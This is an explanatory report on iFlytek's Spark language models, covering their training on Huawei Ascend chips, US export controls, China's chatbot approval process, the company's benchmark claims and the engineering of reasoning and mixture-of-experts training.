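# iFlytek Spark (Xinghuo): a Chinese large language model trained on Huawei Ascend chips

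## iFlytek, Huawei's Ascend chips and the US export controls

Spark (讯飞星火, or Xinghuo) is a family of large language models from iFlytek, a partly state-owned Chinese speech-technology company based in Hefei. It began in May 2023 as a chatbot named SparkDesk and had reached version X2.6 by October 2026. iFlytek says it trains Spark on Ascend chips, designed by the Chinese electronics company Huawei, and uses none from Nvidia, the American firm that supplies most of the world's AI developers. This sets Spark apart from most of its rivals. iFlytek calls its approach "domestic computing power". The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Spark is one of the longest-running trials of what a developer can do without them.

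### The company

Liu Qingfeng founded iFlytek in 1999 while he was a doctoral student at the University of Science and Technology of China, and at first ran it from the campus. Its early business was speech synthesis and recognition. The company listed its shares in Shenzhen in 2008. China Mobile, the state-owned telephone operator, is now the largest shareholder, and the city of Hefei is another major investor. In 2018 the Chinese government named iFlytek one of its national "champions" in AI. A 2017 Human Rights Watch report said the authorities had recorded the voices of tens of thousands of people so that iFlytek's software could recognise them on the phone or in public.

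Education and healthcare have since joined speech as iFlytek's main markets. Its slides for a results briefing on 29 April 2026, *2025年年度暨2026年第一季度业绩说明会* (2026), report revenue of 27.1 billion yuan for 2025, up 16 percent, and a net profit of 839 million yuan. According to the slides, its customers include 36,098 schools, and its medical assistant has supported doctors in more than 1.1 billion consultations. Selling direct access to its models brought in 385 million yuan, a little over one percent of revenue, so Spark makes money mostly as part of other products.

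Many of the buyers are government bodies, state enterprises, schools and hospitals. iFlytek's management said on an investor call on 22 April 2025 that such customers need a system free of foreign control, according to the company's minutes (*科大讯飞股份有限公司投资者关系活动记录表*, 2025). iFlytek therefore has a commercial as well as a legal motive for stressing its domestic hardware, and most of the published figures on how well that hardware works come from iFlytek.

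### What training asks of a chip

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to process text. The text is split into tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one. In training, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens, and after each batch the software calculates how each parameter contributed to the error and adjusts it slightly. Running the finished model, called inference, produces new tokens one at a time without changing the parameters.

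As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. A model with 70 billion parameters, the size of iFlytek's Spark X1, trained on an assumed 10 trillion tokens of text would need 6 × 70 billion × 10 trillion operations, or about 4.2 × 10²⁴. One chip capable of 313 trillion operations a second would take about 425 years. Ten thousand of them would take about 16 days at full speed, or 39 days at 40 percent of peak, which would be a respectable result in practice.

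Memory size limits training, as arithmetic speed does. At two bytes each, 70 billion parameters fill 140 GB, but a common training method needs around 16 bytes per parameter because it also stores gradients and their running averages. The total is about 1,120 GB before counting intermediate results. Holding this takes at least eighteen chips with 64 GB each, or eight with 141 GB.

The chips then have to move the numbers from memory to their arithmetic units, at a rate called memory bandwidth. This rate matters most when a model writes text, because each new token for a single user requires reading all 140 gigabytes. iFlytek says four Ascend 910B cards are enough to run X1. Together they can read 6.4 terabytes a second, which limits output to about 46 tokens a second for one user, however fast the arithmetic. Each read can serve many users at once, but every extra conversation takes up its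 own memory.

Finally, chips that share a model must constantly exchange partial results, and slow links between them leave expensive processors waiting.

### Ascend and Nvidia on paper

iFlytek's April 2026 slides set the two companies' chips side by side on all four counts. Arithmetic is in TFLOPS, trillions of operations a second, and refers to 16-bit numbers except for the 950.

| Chip | Launch | Peak arithmetic (TFLOPS) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Links within a server |
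|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | May 2020 | 312 | 80 GB | 2 TB/s | 600 GB/s |
| Nvidia A800 | Nov 2022 | 312 | 80 GB | 2 TB/s | 400 GB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | Nov 2023 | 989 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Ascend 910B | Q3 2023 | 313 | 64 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 392 GB/s |
| Ascend 910C | Q4 2025 | 800 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 784 GB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | Q2 2026 | 1,000 (8-bit) | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 2 TB/s |
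| Ascend 950DT | Q4 2026 | 1,000 (8-bit) | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 2 TB/s |

Most of Spark's documented training ran on the 910B, which has about the same peak arithmetic speed as the A100 (313 teraflops against 312) but a fifth less memory and memory bandwidth. Its chip-to-chip links are about as fast as those of the A800, the version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China. The H200, which came out only months after the 910B, is much further ahead, with three times the peak arithmetic speed, 141 GB of memory against 64 GB, and 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth against 1.6 TB/s. iFlytek itself acknowledges a clear shortfall in memory compared with the H200, and this shortfall became pressing when the company turned to training agents in 2026.

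iFlytek expects the 950 to draw level with the H200 on key measures. For the memory and links of the 950DT that is about right. The arithmetic is another matter, since the table's 1,000 TFLOPS are for 8-bit numbers, a coarser format in which chips usually run twice as fast. The H200 manages nearly 2,000 in that format. Nor do both versions of the 950 suit training equally well. Huawei intends the 950PR for recommendation systems and for "prefill", the stage at which a model reads a prompt, and Converge Digest, reporting Huawei's plans, gives the fourth quarter of 2026 for the 950DT, the version meant for training.

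### The software between model and chip

Based on the figures in the table, a 910B cluster should train at perhaps 80 percent of the speed of an equal number of A100s when memory is the bottleneck, and at about the same speed when arithmetic is. iFlytek's first attempts reached 30 to 50 percent of the A100s' speed. Most of that gap must come from something other than these hardware differences, most likely from software.

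Nvidia's chips come with CUDA, a programming platform the company has developed since 2007. It includes finely tuned routines for the operations that models use most, and researchers generally write and test new methods on it first. Huawei's counterpart is CANN, which translates a model's operations into instructions for Ascend chips and supplies a library of ready-made routines. Programmers can write any missing routines in a language called Ascend C. MindSpore, a framework for defining and training models, runs on top of CANN and is comparable to PyTorch, which most Nvidia users work with.

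When a new model design appears, a team using Nvidia hardware can often download efficient code for it within days, whereas a team using Ascend may have to write and tune its own. iFlytek told investors in April 2025 that the weak software ecosystem around domestic chips had put its models two to three months behind the industry's best. It also said that Huawei had given it deep access to the chip's underlying logic and development tools, and a say in early plans for the next generation. Few customers can count on such help, so iFlytek's results are a poor guide to what an ordinary buyer of Ascend chips would get. Converge Digest reported that Huawei planned to publish CANN's interfaces and its "Mind" series of tools by the end of 2025. This should narrow the gap with Nvidia.

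Software cannot fix all of the 910B's limitations. The chip does not support training in 8-bit numbers, which take up half the memory of 16-bit numbers. iFlytek said it also could not use DualPipe on the chip. The Chinese developer DeepSeek uses this scheduling method to overlap calculation and communication.

### The American rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. It put iFlytek on its Entity List in October 2019 over the company's alleged role in mass surveillance and human rights abuses in Xinjiang. Anyone sending a listed company goods, software or technology covered by US export rules needs a licence.

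In October 2022 BIS restricted exports of advanced AI chips to all Chinese buyers. The first version of the rule covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips, and Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with its links slowed from 600 to 400 GB/s. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test. The main measure became "total processing performance", which is peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in the format, with a threshold of 4,800. The A800 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, so the new rule covered it. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with far slower arithmetic but plenty of memory.

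In April 2025 the US government halted sales of the H20 as well. iFlytek told investors that month that if Washington cut off supply altogether, rivals who relied on Nvidia would lose their advantage and its own extra spending on domestic chips would pay off. The government reversed the halt three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)*, issued on 13 May 2025, lists the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as chips that Huawei probably developed or produced in violation of US law. BIS reasons that such chips almost certainly depend on American design software or on manufacturing equipment derived from American technology. Huawei would therefore have needed a licence to send its design files to the factory, and the factory would have needed another to send back the finished chips. Without those licences,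 General Prohibition 10 applies. It forbids anyone to buy, use, finance or service an item knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Penalties include fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges, and BIS addresses the warning to companies both in the US and abroad.

The guidance probably changed little for iFlytek's training runs in China, because the company had already been under sanctions for more than five years. It affects foreign customers more. iFlytek hopes to sell Spark in Belt and Road countries as a second option alongside American technology, and a buyer in the Gulf or South-East Asia who installs it on Ascend servers takes on a legal risk.

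By late 2026, both Washington and Beijing were holding back Nvidia's chips. Washington began to consider H200 exports case by case in January and approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing then limited imports to reduce dependence on American technology. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, puts the number of H200s waiting in Hong Kong at around 600,000. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped these shipments but gave no reason.

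Two days later a new rule took effect. BIS (2026) presents it as a way to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in third countries to access chips they cannot import. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China more than 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H200s. The rule also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS had never enforced. Since iFlytek says it trains on Ascend chips in China, the rule mainly burdens competitors that rent Nvidia capacity abroad.

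Chip factories must also presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip, and the November rule gives them fewer ways to rebut that presumption. Huawei's own chip supply illustrates why BIS is concerned.

### How domestic is an Ascend chip?

Huawei designs the Ascend series in China, but it is less clear who manufactures it. Such a chip has a die, the piece of silicon that holds the processor, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) around it. Only a handful of companies can make dies or HBM good enough for AI training.

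TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, examined several samples of the 910C and concluded that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made the dies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The memory came from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC’* identifies it as HBM2E, an older generation, and says the findings suggest Huawei was drawing on stockpiles.

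In a passage quoted by TechPowerUp, the research firm SemiAnalysis makes the broader claim that the vast majority of both 910B and 910C chips are made with TSMC's 7-nanometre process, though SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can also produce them. TSMC could not legally supply Huawei, but Particle News' *Teardowns find TSMC and Samsung parts in Huawei AI chips* relays an analysts' estimate that Huawei obtained nearly three million dies through an intermediary, the Chinese chip designer Sophgo, before TSMC cut Sophgo off. That estimate is third-hand and deserves caution. The teardown is much firmer evidence, but it covers only a few samples of the 910C and none of the chips in iFlytek's clusters.

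If SemiAnalysis is right about the 910B, the "domestic computing power" behind much of Spark's training was Chinese in chip design and software but probably not in manufacture. The chips' origin also affects supply, because once a stockpile of foreign dies and memory runs out, replacing it depends on what Chinese factories can produce. Huawei has addressed the memory part of this problem for its next generation, the 950, which it says will use two proprietary types of HBM, HiBL 1.0 in the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 in the 950DT.

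## 2023 and 2024: launch, state approval and the claim to match GPT-4

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In December, iFlytek started a project to build a general language model, with specialised versions for education, medicine, cars and other industries. Liu Qingfeng, iFlytek's chairman, presented the model, SparkDesk, in Hefei on 6 May 2023. On stage he had it assess student essays and write a story about Confucius attending the 2008 Beijing Olympics, Global Times reported.

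According to TechNode's *iFlytek unveils large language model, claims it outperforms ChatGPT* (2023), Liu said SparkDesk was already better than ChatGPT at generating text, answering factual questions and mathematics. He said it would overtake ChatGPT in Chinese and equal it in English by October. Three days later, according to Gelonghui's *科大訊飛(002230.SZ)星火大模型後續里程碑目標* (2023), the company told investors it aimed to add answers drawing on a search tool by 9 June, improve code and image handling by 15 August, and match ChatGPT by 24 October. In August Liu added a harder target, to match OpenAI's stronger GPT-4 model in the first half of 2024.

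iFlytek released a new version on each of those dates. Whether the models did what Liu had promised is a separate matter.

| Spark version | Release | What was new | OpenAI's leading models at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6 May 2023 | First public demonstration | GPT-4 (March 2023) |
| 1.5 | 9 June 2023 | Open-ended questions, longer conversations, mathematics; phone app | GPT-4 |
| 2.0 | 15 August 2023 | Code; images and other media | GPT-4 |
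| 3.0 | 24 October 2023 | General upgrade, said to match GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| 3.5 | 30 January 2024 | Training on Feixing-1; a speech model; an open 13B model | GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) |
| 4.0 | 27 June 2024 | General upgrade, said to match GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o (May 2024) |
| 4.0 Turbo | 24 October 2024 | Said to beat GPT-4 Turbo overall, and GPT-4o in mathematics and code | GPT-4o; o1-preview (September 2024) |

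After the launch, users who asked Spark who it was sometimes got answers that mentioned ChatGPT or OpenAI, and a rumour spread that iFlytek had put its own name on ChatGPT. iFlytek told investors on 11 May that the training text contained many mentions of both names, and that language models are easily led on questions about their own identity. It added that Spark responded faster than ChatGPT, which would be impossible if it were passing questions on to ChatGPT. That is a fair argument against a live connection, but the training text could still have included answers written by ChatGPT, which were already common on the web.

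### How a chatbot gets approval

At first only selected users could try Spark. To open it to everyone, iFlytek needed approval from the Chinese authorities, under rules that took effect on the day it released version 2.0.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The measures came into force on 15 August 2023 and apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not cover research or internal use, so a company can train and test a model before it applies for approval.

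The Measures require developers to get training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. The model's output must "uphold core socialist values" and must not promote terrorism, discriminate, or incite people to overthrow the state.

The service then undergoes a security assessment, which the Measures require for any service with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity to mobilise society. In practice, this includes any chatbot open to the public. The developer assesses its own system and submits the results, and officials also question the model. The local branch of the CAC usually reviews an application before the central office does.

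The developer must also file its algorithm under 2022 rules that the CAC originally wrote for recommendation systems. The filing describes the algorithm's type and use and includes a self-assessment. The rules allow a company ten working days after starting a service to file, but for public chatbots the CAC has turned the whole procedure into something close to a licence required before launch.

There was no published pass mark when Spark first went through this process. In February 2024 a national standards committee, TC260, set out what an assessment should contain, and its thresholds give an idea of what the regulator was looking for when it approved Spark. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions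 that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample of legitimate questions. The legitimate questions include some about Chinese history and politics, so a developer cannot pass by blocking every sensitive subject. The tests are mostly about content and have little to do with how capable a model is.

Spark opened to the public in early September 2023 after the central authorities approved it, according to China Daily's *iFlytek unveils latest version of its large language model* (2023). Adminso's *IFlytek executives interpret financial reports* (2023), a machine-translated account of an investor call that October, gives the date as 5 September and reports more than a million users within 14 hours. On the same day iFlytek began selling developers direct access to the models. In the largest packages, version 1.5 cost 0.14 yuan per 10,000 tokens and version 2.0 cost twice as much.

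### The essay on the learning tablet

After approval, a company remains responsible under the Interim Measures for what its service generates, as if it had produced the content itself. When the company finds illegal material, it must stop the service from generating it, remove it, adjust the model and report to the authorities.

On 24 October 2023, seven weeks after Spark's opening, Liu presented version 3.0 as reports circulated that an iFlytek study tablet had shown a child a text critical of Mao Zedong. The text called Mao "narrow-minded" and "intolerant" for starting the Cultural Revolution, according to Reuters' *Shares in China's iFlyTek tumble after reports AI-powered device criticised Mao*. iFlytek's shares fell by the daily limit of 10 percent, reducing the company's market value by about 12 billion yuan.

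*IFLYTEK suffered from "censorship" and lost 12 billion yuan in one day* (Tongzhou Old Cat, 2023) reports that the text was a third-party article titled "Lin Xiangru". Liu said a supplier had put it on the device for a trial, and that iFlytek had punished both the supplier and its own staff. If so, Spark did not write it. Reuters, which could not verify the parent's account, was therefore probably wrong to treat the affair as an example of how unpredictable generative AI can be. Liu's remedy was to apply the language model's content checks to the tablet, which suggests that the company was screening Spark's output more strictly than its suppliers' articles.

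It is unclear how much of the fall was due to the article. Jiemian's *iFlytek experiences significant stock loss despite good news* also cites the company's finances, since net profit for the first three quarters had dropped by 76 percent. But iFlytek had published those results on 19 October, so investors had already had two full trading days to react. Pandaily's *iFlytek Unveils Large Model “Spark 3.0” Amidst Stock Price Hitting Daily Limit* (2023) gives the tablet as the most probable cause, and the timing supports this.

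### What the first versions ran on

Accounts conflict about what hardware iFlytek used for the early versions. In May 2023 TechNode, citing the Chinese business outlet Caixin, reported that iFlytek had developed SparkDesk on Ascend chips. But Feixing-1, the Ascend cluster that iFlytek says it used for its later models, did not open until October.

Liu's remarks suggest a gradual switch. In late August he told a business forum that developers had until then basically trained large language models on Nvidia's chips, and that "we" could do only minor tuning and training, apparently meaning on Chinese hardware. He said this problem was now largely solved, according to Li (2023) in *iFlytek founder Liu Qingfeng*. iFlytek and Huawei had started jointly writing fast routines for Ascend at the beginning of the year, only months before version 1.0.

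Full training on Ascend chips is documented only from version 3.5, of January 2024, onwards. The clearest evidence is iFlytek's annual report for 2023, *2023 年年度报告* (2024), which calls 3.5 the first model open to the general public to be trained on an entirely domestic computing platform. iFlytek could hardly have claimed this if versions 1.0 to 3.0 had already met the same standard. The chip's history fits too, since iFlytek dates the launch of the Ascend 910B to the third quarter of 2023, after versions 1.0 and 1.5 had come out. iFlytek may well have used Ascend chips for some of the work on the early models, such as fine-tuning them or answering users' questions.

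Liu also said at the August forum that Huawei's chip already had the same capability as Nvidia's A100. That was true of peak arithmetic speed but optimistic for training, given how slowly iFlytek's first attempts had run. Some later figures are more exaggerated. *Chinese AI Firm iFlyTek Trains LLMs on Huawei Platform, Defying US Restrictions*, from tech360.tv, reports that the 910B outperforms the A100 by 80 to 120 percent, which is probably a misstatement of "80 to 120 percent of the A100's performance".

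In August 2023, before iFlytek had a large Ascend cluster of its own, it and Huawei released a small Ascend appliance, a package of hardware and software that companies, schools and hospitals could use to build private models. Yicai (2023) lists three sizes, for models of 13 billion, 65 billion and 175 billion parameters. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, full training of the smallest model takes 208 GB of memory, or four cards with 64 GB each. The largest takes 2,800 GB, or 44 cards. Most buyers of the larger sizes were therefore probably adapting a model that iFlytek had already trained, which takes far less memory when only a small share of the parameters is adjusted. Sales were slow to arrive. iFlytek told investors in October that customers needed at least six months to get from first enquiries to a tender, and that private installations were still being planned and tested.

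### Feixing-1

iFlytek and Huawei opened Feixing-1 on 24 October 2023, a week after Washington extended its export controls to the A800. iFlytek's annual report describes it as the first Chinese platform with 10,000 domestic chips able to support the training of a model with a trillion parameters. Several hundred engineers from the two companies had worked on its software.

Training time is a tighter constraint than memory. A trillion parameters at 16 bytes each fill 16,000 GB, which 250 cards can store. But if 10,000 910B cards ran at 40 percent of their peak speed on 10 trillion tokens of text, a model with a trillion parameters, all of them active, would take about a year and a half to train. One with 100 billion, roughly the size iFlytek gives for version 3.5, would take 55 days, or 111 days at half that efficiency. Version 3.5 came out 98 days after Feixing-1 opened. iFlytek's account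 is therefore plausible, though it leaves little spare time. The company may have used less text, started before the official opening or built on an earlier model.

Large clusters also break down often. Training software saves the model's state at intervals as a "checkpoint", and when a chip or cable fails, all the machines have to go back to the last one. Huawei, which supplied the storage for Feixing-1, says a cluster of several thousand cards has about one fault a day and used to need at least 15 minutes to resume. Huawei's OceanStor system reads and writes checkpoints at around a terabyte a second, which the company says cut the restart time to one minute.

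Huawei advertises this as a fifteenfold improvement. With one fault a day, the cluster gains 14 minutes, or about one percent of its time. The larger benefit may be that quick saving lets engineers save more often, so each failure destroys less work.

On the day it released version 3.5, iFlytek also published the parameters of a smaller model, 星火开源-13B, its first open model. It offered the model free to developers, universities and companies, with tools for adapting it. The code went to a section of the Chinese hosting site Gitee devoted to Huawei's MindSpore framework. The framework's developers, in MindSpore (2024), credit their software with raising training efficiency by 40 percent but give no baseline. They also say the model did markedly better than other open models of its size at tasks such as rewriting and translation. The release was useful to Huawei because anyone who wanted to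 try the model had a reason to install the Ascend software.

In the first quarter of 2024, iFlytek spent about 300 million yuan more than a year earlier on developing its models, finding uses for them and securing its supply chain, and made a net loss of 300 million yuan, according to iFlytek (2024).

### Did Spark match ChatGPT?

The first ranking that iFlytek advertised widely came from a research centre of Xinhua, the state news agency, in August 2023. The centre tested Chinese models with 500 questions and compared their answers with the level of people with higher education. Ma (2023) reports in *iFlytek's SparkDesk ranks first in domestic AI large language models* that Spark came first overall, ahead of models from Baidu, SenseTime and Alibaba, and led on two of the four measures, "intelligence" and usefulness as a tool. Ma gives no scores and does not say who marked the answers. The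 ranking covered only domestic models, so it does not show how far Spark was from ChatGPT. Liu said later that month that a gap remained.

For version 3.0 in October, Liu relied on a report by the Guoyan Institute of Economic Research, which belongs to a research centre of the State Council, China's cabinet. The institute found Spark stronger overall than ChatGPT. Pandaily adds that Spark did especially well in education, healthcare and law. iFlytek had long sold products in all three fields and presumably had good data for them, so a test weighted towards those fields would have favoured Spark. Neither China Daily nor Pandaily reports the institute's questions or scores.

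Deng's *iFlytek and Huawei announced large-scale model to benchmark against GPT4* gives the only available scores, which are 85.1 percent for version 3.0 and 84.3 percent for ChatGPT on a set of English tasks. iFlytek based its English comparison on 48 kinds of task that it attributes to OpenAI. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of 0.8 points on a test with, for example, 1,000 questions. If iFlytek ran the test fairly, the result is good evidence of parity on those tasks but no evidence of a lead. iFlytek claimed only to be level in English.

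"ChatGPT" here meant GPT-3.5, the model behind the original chatbot of November 2022. If iFlytek's claim was accurate, version 3.0 reached that level in October 2023, eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By then, paying ChatGPT users had had GPT-4, a better model, for seven months.

iFlytek did not hide this. At the launch Liu named four areas in which Spark trailed GPT-4: complex reasoning, learning from a few examples, very long texts, and combining text with images and other media. Liu Cong, who ran iFlytek's research institute, was blunter in November. He told Zhou (2023), in *Dialogue with iFLYTEK Liu Cong*, that GPT-4 could decide for itself when to call another program and that the difference in algorithms was "huge", with shortages of computing power and good data on top.

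### Did it match GPT-4?

Two months after that interview, iFlytek said version 3.5 had overtaken GPT-4 Turbo in language understanding, mathematics and spoken interaction. It said the model reached 96 percent of GPT-4 Turbo's level in code and 91 percent of the level of GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model, in understanding images. These percentages are ratios of scores, so if GPT-4 Turbo got 80 out of 100 on the code test, version 3.5 would have got about 77. They don't measure how hard the questions were, and two models with similar averages can still differ greatly on the hardest problems.

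The Guoyan Institute again ranked Spark first in China that January. Yet in its annual report, published in April, iFlytek wrote that it was still training a larger model to match GPT-4, so it evidently did not think Spark 3.5 had done so in every area.

That larger effort led to version 4.0, which iFlytek trained on Feixing-1 and released on 27 June 2024, three days before Liu's deadline. Guosen Securities (2024), a Chinese broker, reported the company's main claims that 4.0 matched GPT-4 Turbo overall, beat it at text generation, language understanding and mathematics, and came first on eight of twelve well-known Chinese and English test sets. Guosen also said that Spark interpreted images better than GPT-4o in areas such as finance and medicine.

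Standard test sets are an improvement on a private list of 500 questions because others can repeat the test. But their questions, and often the answers, are on the internet, and a model trained on them will score better than it deserves. Developers can also tune a model for the tests they plan to report, and choose which results to mention. These problems affect every company's results, including OpenAI's, but here iFlytek also chose the comparison behind its own claim. Most of the outside bodies it cites are Chinese state institutions, and iFlytek is partly state-owned. The main exception is the Chinese edition of *MIT Technology Review*, which called Spark China's "smartest" model in August 2023, again in a comparison of domestic models.

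By mid-2024, Spark was probably in the same range as GPT-4 Turbo on many routine tasks, particularly in Chinese, but there is too little evidence to show that it was equal on difficult ones. If iFlytek's claims are right, it matched GPT-4 Turbo less than eight months after that model's release, compared with eleven months for the original ChatGPT. This comparison somewhat overstates the company's progress, because GPT-4 Turbo was a faster and cheaper refinement of GPT-4, which had been released fifteen months before iFlytek claimed to have caught up.

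iFlytek released 4.0 Turbo in October 2024. The company said it beat GPT-4 Turbo in all seven of the abilities iFlytek tracks, and GPT-4o in mathematics and code. These comparisons were again out of date, because six weeks earlier OpenAI had released o1-preview, which was trained to reason at length before answering and was far better than GPT-4o at mathematics and code.

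## 2025: training reasoning and mixture-of-experts models on the Ascend 910B

iFlytek released its first reasoning model, Spark X1, on 15 January 2025, four months after OpenAI introduced this kind of model with o1-preview. Reasoning models learn to write long chains of intermediate steps through reinforcement learning, in which the training software rewards chains that end in a correct answer. Five days after X1's release, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that became the Chinese model that others were usually compared with.

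According to the Chinese technology site ijiwei, iFlytek's researchers had X1 solve problems at its launch from the university entrance exam, school olympiads and AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school pupils. The company said X1 was the best in China at mathematics in Chinese. *China releases Spark X1 deep reasoning model* (Liu Jiaxin, 2025) calls X1 a joint product of iFlytek and Huawei.

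iFlytek upgraded X1 on 20 April and said it now rivalled o1 and R1 with fewer parameters, as Ma (2025), in *iFlytek claims its latest LLM rivals OpenAI and DeepSeek*, reports. The Star's *No need for Nvidia* (2025) sets the announcement against Washington's new restrictions on Nvidia's H20, which made a model trained without Nvidia chips easier to sell. By August iFlytek was telling investors that X1 matched o3, OpenAI's newer reasoning model, overall. It gave them no scores for either comparison.

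iFlytek describes X1 as an order of magnitude smaller than R1 because it has 70 billion parameters to R1's 671 billion. This is accurate for memory but misleading for computation, because R1 is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model that uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. X1 appears to use all 70 billion, which would require nearly twice as much calculation per token.

The memory saving still matters to a hospital or ministry buying its own servers. At two bytes per parameter, R1 takes up 1,342 GB and needs at least 21 Ascend 910B cards, while X1 fits on four. iFlytek says X1 runs on an eighth of the hardware R1 needs, which implies 32 cards for R1, or four eight-card servers. It also says that adapting X1 to a particular industry takes 16 cards, compared with 256 for R1.

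Spark X1.5, released on 6 November 2025, was an MoE model. Pandaily's *iFlytek Unveils "Spark X1.5" Deep Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that it has 293 billion parameters, of which 30 billion are active for each token. It therefore has four times as many parameters as X1 but does less than half the arithmetic per token. Pandaily adds that it runs on a single Ascend server. Eight 910B cards have 512 GB of memory, but the parameters take up 586 GB at two bytes each, so iFlytek must either compress them or use a server with more memory.

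The best-known claim about X1.5 is that it reached 95 percent of GPT-5's performance. OpenAI had released GPT-5 in August. iFlytek's *2025年年度报告* (2026) gives the figure in a passage about the model's coverage of more than 130 languages, and uses GPT-5 at its "high" reasoning setting as the baseline. KrASIA's *iFlytek unveils Spark X1.5 model* makes the much larger claim that X1.5 reached 95 percent of GPT-5's overall capability. It also reports that X1.5 achieved 93 percent of "international benchmark performance", which looks like a garbled version of a figure for training speed.

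### The entrance exam as a test

Several Chinese news outlets gave the June 2025 university entrance exam to a range of models. iFlytek lists three of the results:

| Outlet | Task | Models tested | Spark's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiemian | Chinese essay | 6 | 53 out of 60 |
| Beijing News | English essay | 6 | 19.5 out of 20 |
| ITHome | Mathematics | 7 | 141 out of 150 |

According to the company's annual report, X1 came first in both essays and was one of only two models to score above 140 in mathematics.

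These tests have an advantage over most of the rankings that iFlytek cites because their questions were new. If the outlets used the April version, X1 could not have seen them in training. But the tests included only one essay per language, and a different marker could easily change the score by a few points. The exam also suits iFlytek unusually well, because its automatic marking systems serve more than 40 exam projects, including university entrance exams, and few developers can know as much about what markers reward. The mark of 141 shows that X1 was very good at school mathematics, but not that it matched o1 on research problems or large programming tasks.

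Pandaily reports that X1.5 placed first on AIME 2025. That year's two exams have 30 questions in total, so each correct answer is worth 3.3 percentage points, and the questions had been public since February. iFlytek's slides also show the medical version of Spark in first place on MedBench, a Chinese medical leaderboard. None of these results is an independent comparison of X1 or X1.5 with o1, R1 and GPT-5 across general tasks.

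Huawei's own models offer some indirect support. *Pangu Ultra* (2025), by Huawei's Pangu Team, reports that a 135-billion-parameter model trained on Ascend chips scored close to R1, including 80.8 against 79.8 percent on AIME 2024 and 74.2 against 71.5 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions. It was therefore probably possible to reach R1's level on this hardware. Some of Huawei's other scores are suspect, though. On one reading test, the untuned version of Pangu Ultra got 97 percent, while three well-known competitors got between 50 and 57 percent. This gap suggests that the questions were in Pangu Ultra's training data or that the test conditions differed.

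### Why reinforcement learning ran slowly

In each round of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to every problem in a batch. A checker grades them, and the software then adjusts the parameters to make the better answers more likely. The next round starts with the updated model.

Updating the model depends mainly on arithmetic speed because it processes whole answers at once, while writing the answers depends on memory bandwidth, where the 910B is weaker than the A800. Eight 910Bs can together read a 70-billion-parameter model about 91 times a second, once for each token, so one answer of 10,000 tokens takes at least 109 seconds. Eight A800s need 88 seconds. iFlytek started at about 30 percent of the A800's speed, so bandwidth accounts for only part of the gap.

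Much of the remaining loss probably occurred between the two stages. Answers vary greatly in length, and chips that finish early have to wait for the longest answer. Writing and updating also usually run in separate programs that divide the model among the chips differently, so the software must rearrange the parameters after every update, and leftover copies take up memory. *MindSpeed RL* (2025), which describes a framework for reinforcement learning on Ascend, treats these redundant copies and the overhead of passing answers between programs as the main problems.

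*Pangu Embedded* (2025) describes how Huawei handled the waiting problem when it trained a reasoning model on 1,024 Ascend chips. Parts of the system can continue with slightly outdated data, up to a set limit, instead of all waiting for the slowest. The system also splits long answers into pieces that fit the chips' memory. iFlytek has published no comparable description of its own system. It says only that it and Huawei solved problems with the interaction between training and inference, the speed of generation and the chip's basic routines.

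### Why mixture-of-experts training ran slowly

An MoE model contains many small sub-networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Because the experts are on different chips, the system must send each token's data to the chosen experts and back at every MoE layer. During training, it must also send the error signals used to update the model to those experts and back.

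Sending data between chips can take longer than the calculation itself in a mixture-of-experts model. Huawei's 718-billion-parameter model, described in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), has 61 layers and sends each token to eight of 256 experts. Each token is represented by 7,680 numbers, or about 15 kilobytes, so sending eight copies out and eight back across 61 layers moves about 15 megabytes. In the cluster that trained Pangu Ultra, each chip's link to other servers carried 25 gigabytes a second, so sending all of this between servers would take 0.6 milliseconds. One 910B at full speed does the arithmetic for the same token in a quarter of a millisecond. The 0.6 milliseconds is a worst case, since some experts will be in the same server.

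Huawei reduced the load on the slow links between servers by sending data between servers first and then distributing it to individual experts over the much faster links inside each server. With Huawei's settings, three copies of each token cross the slow links instead of eight.

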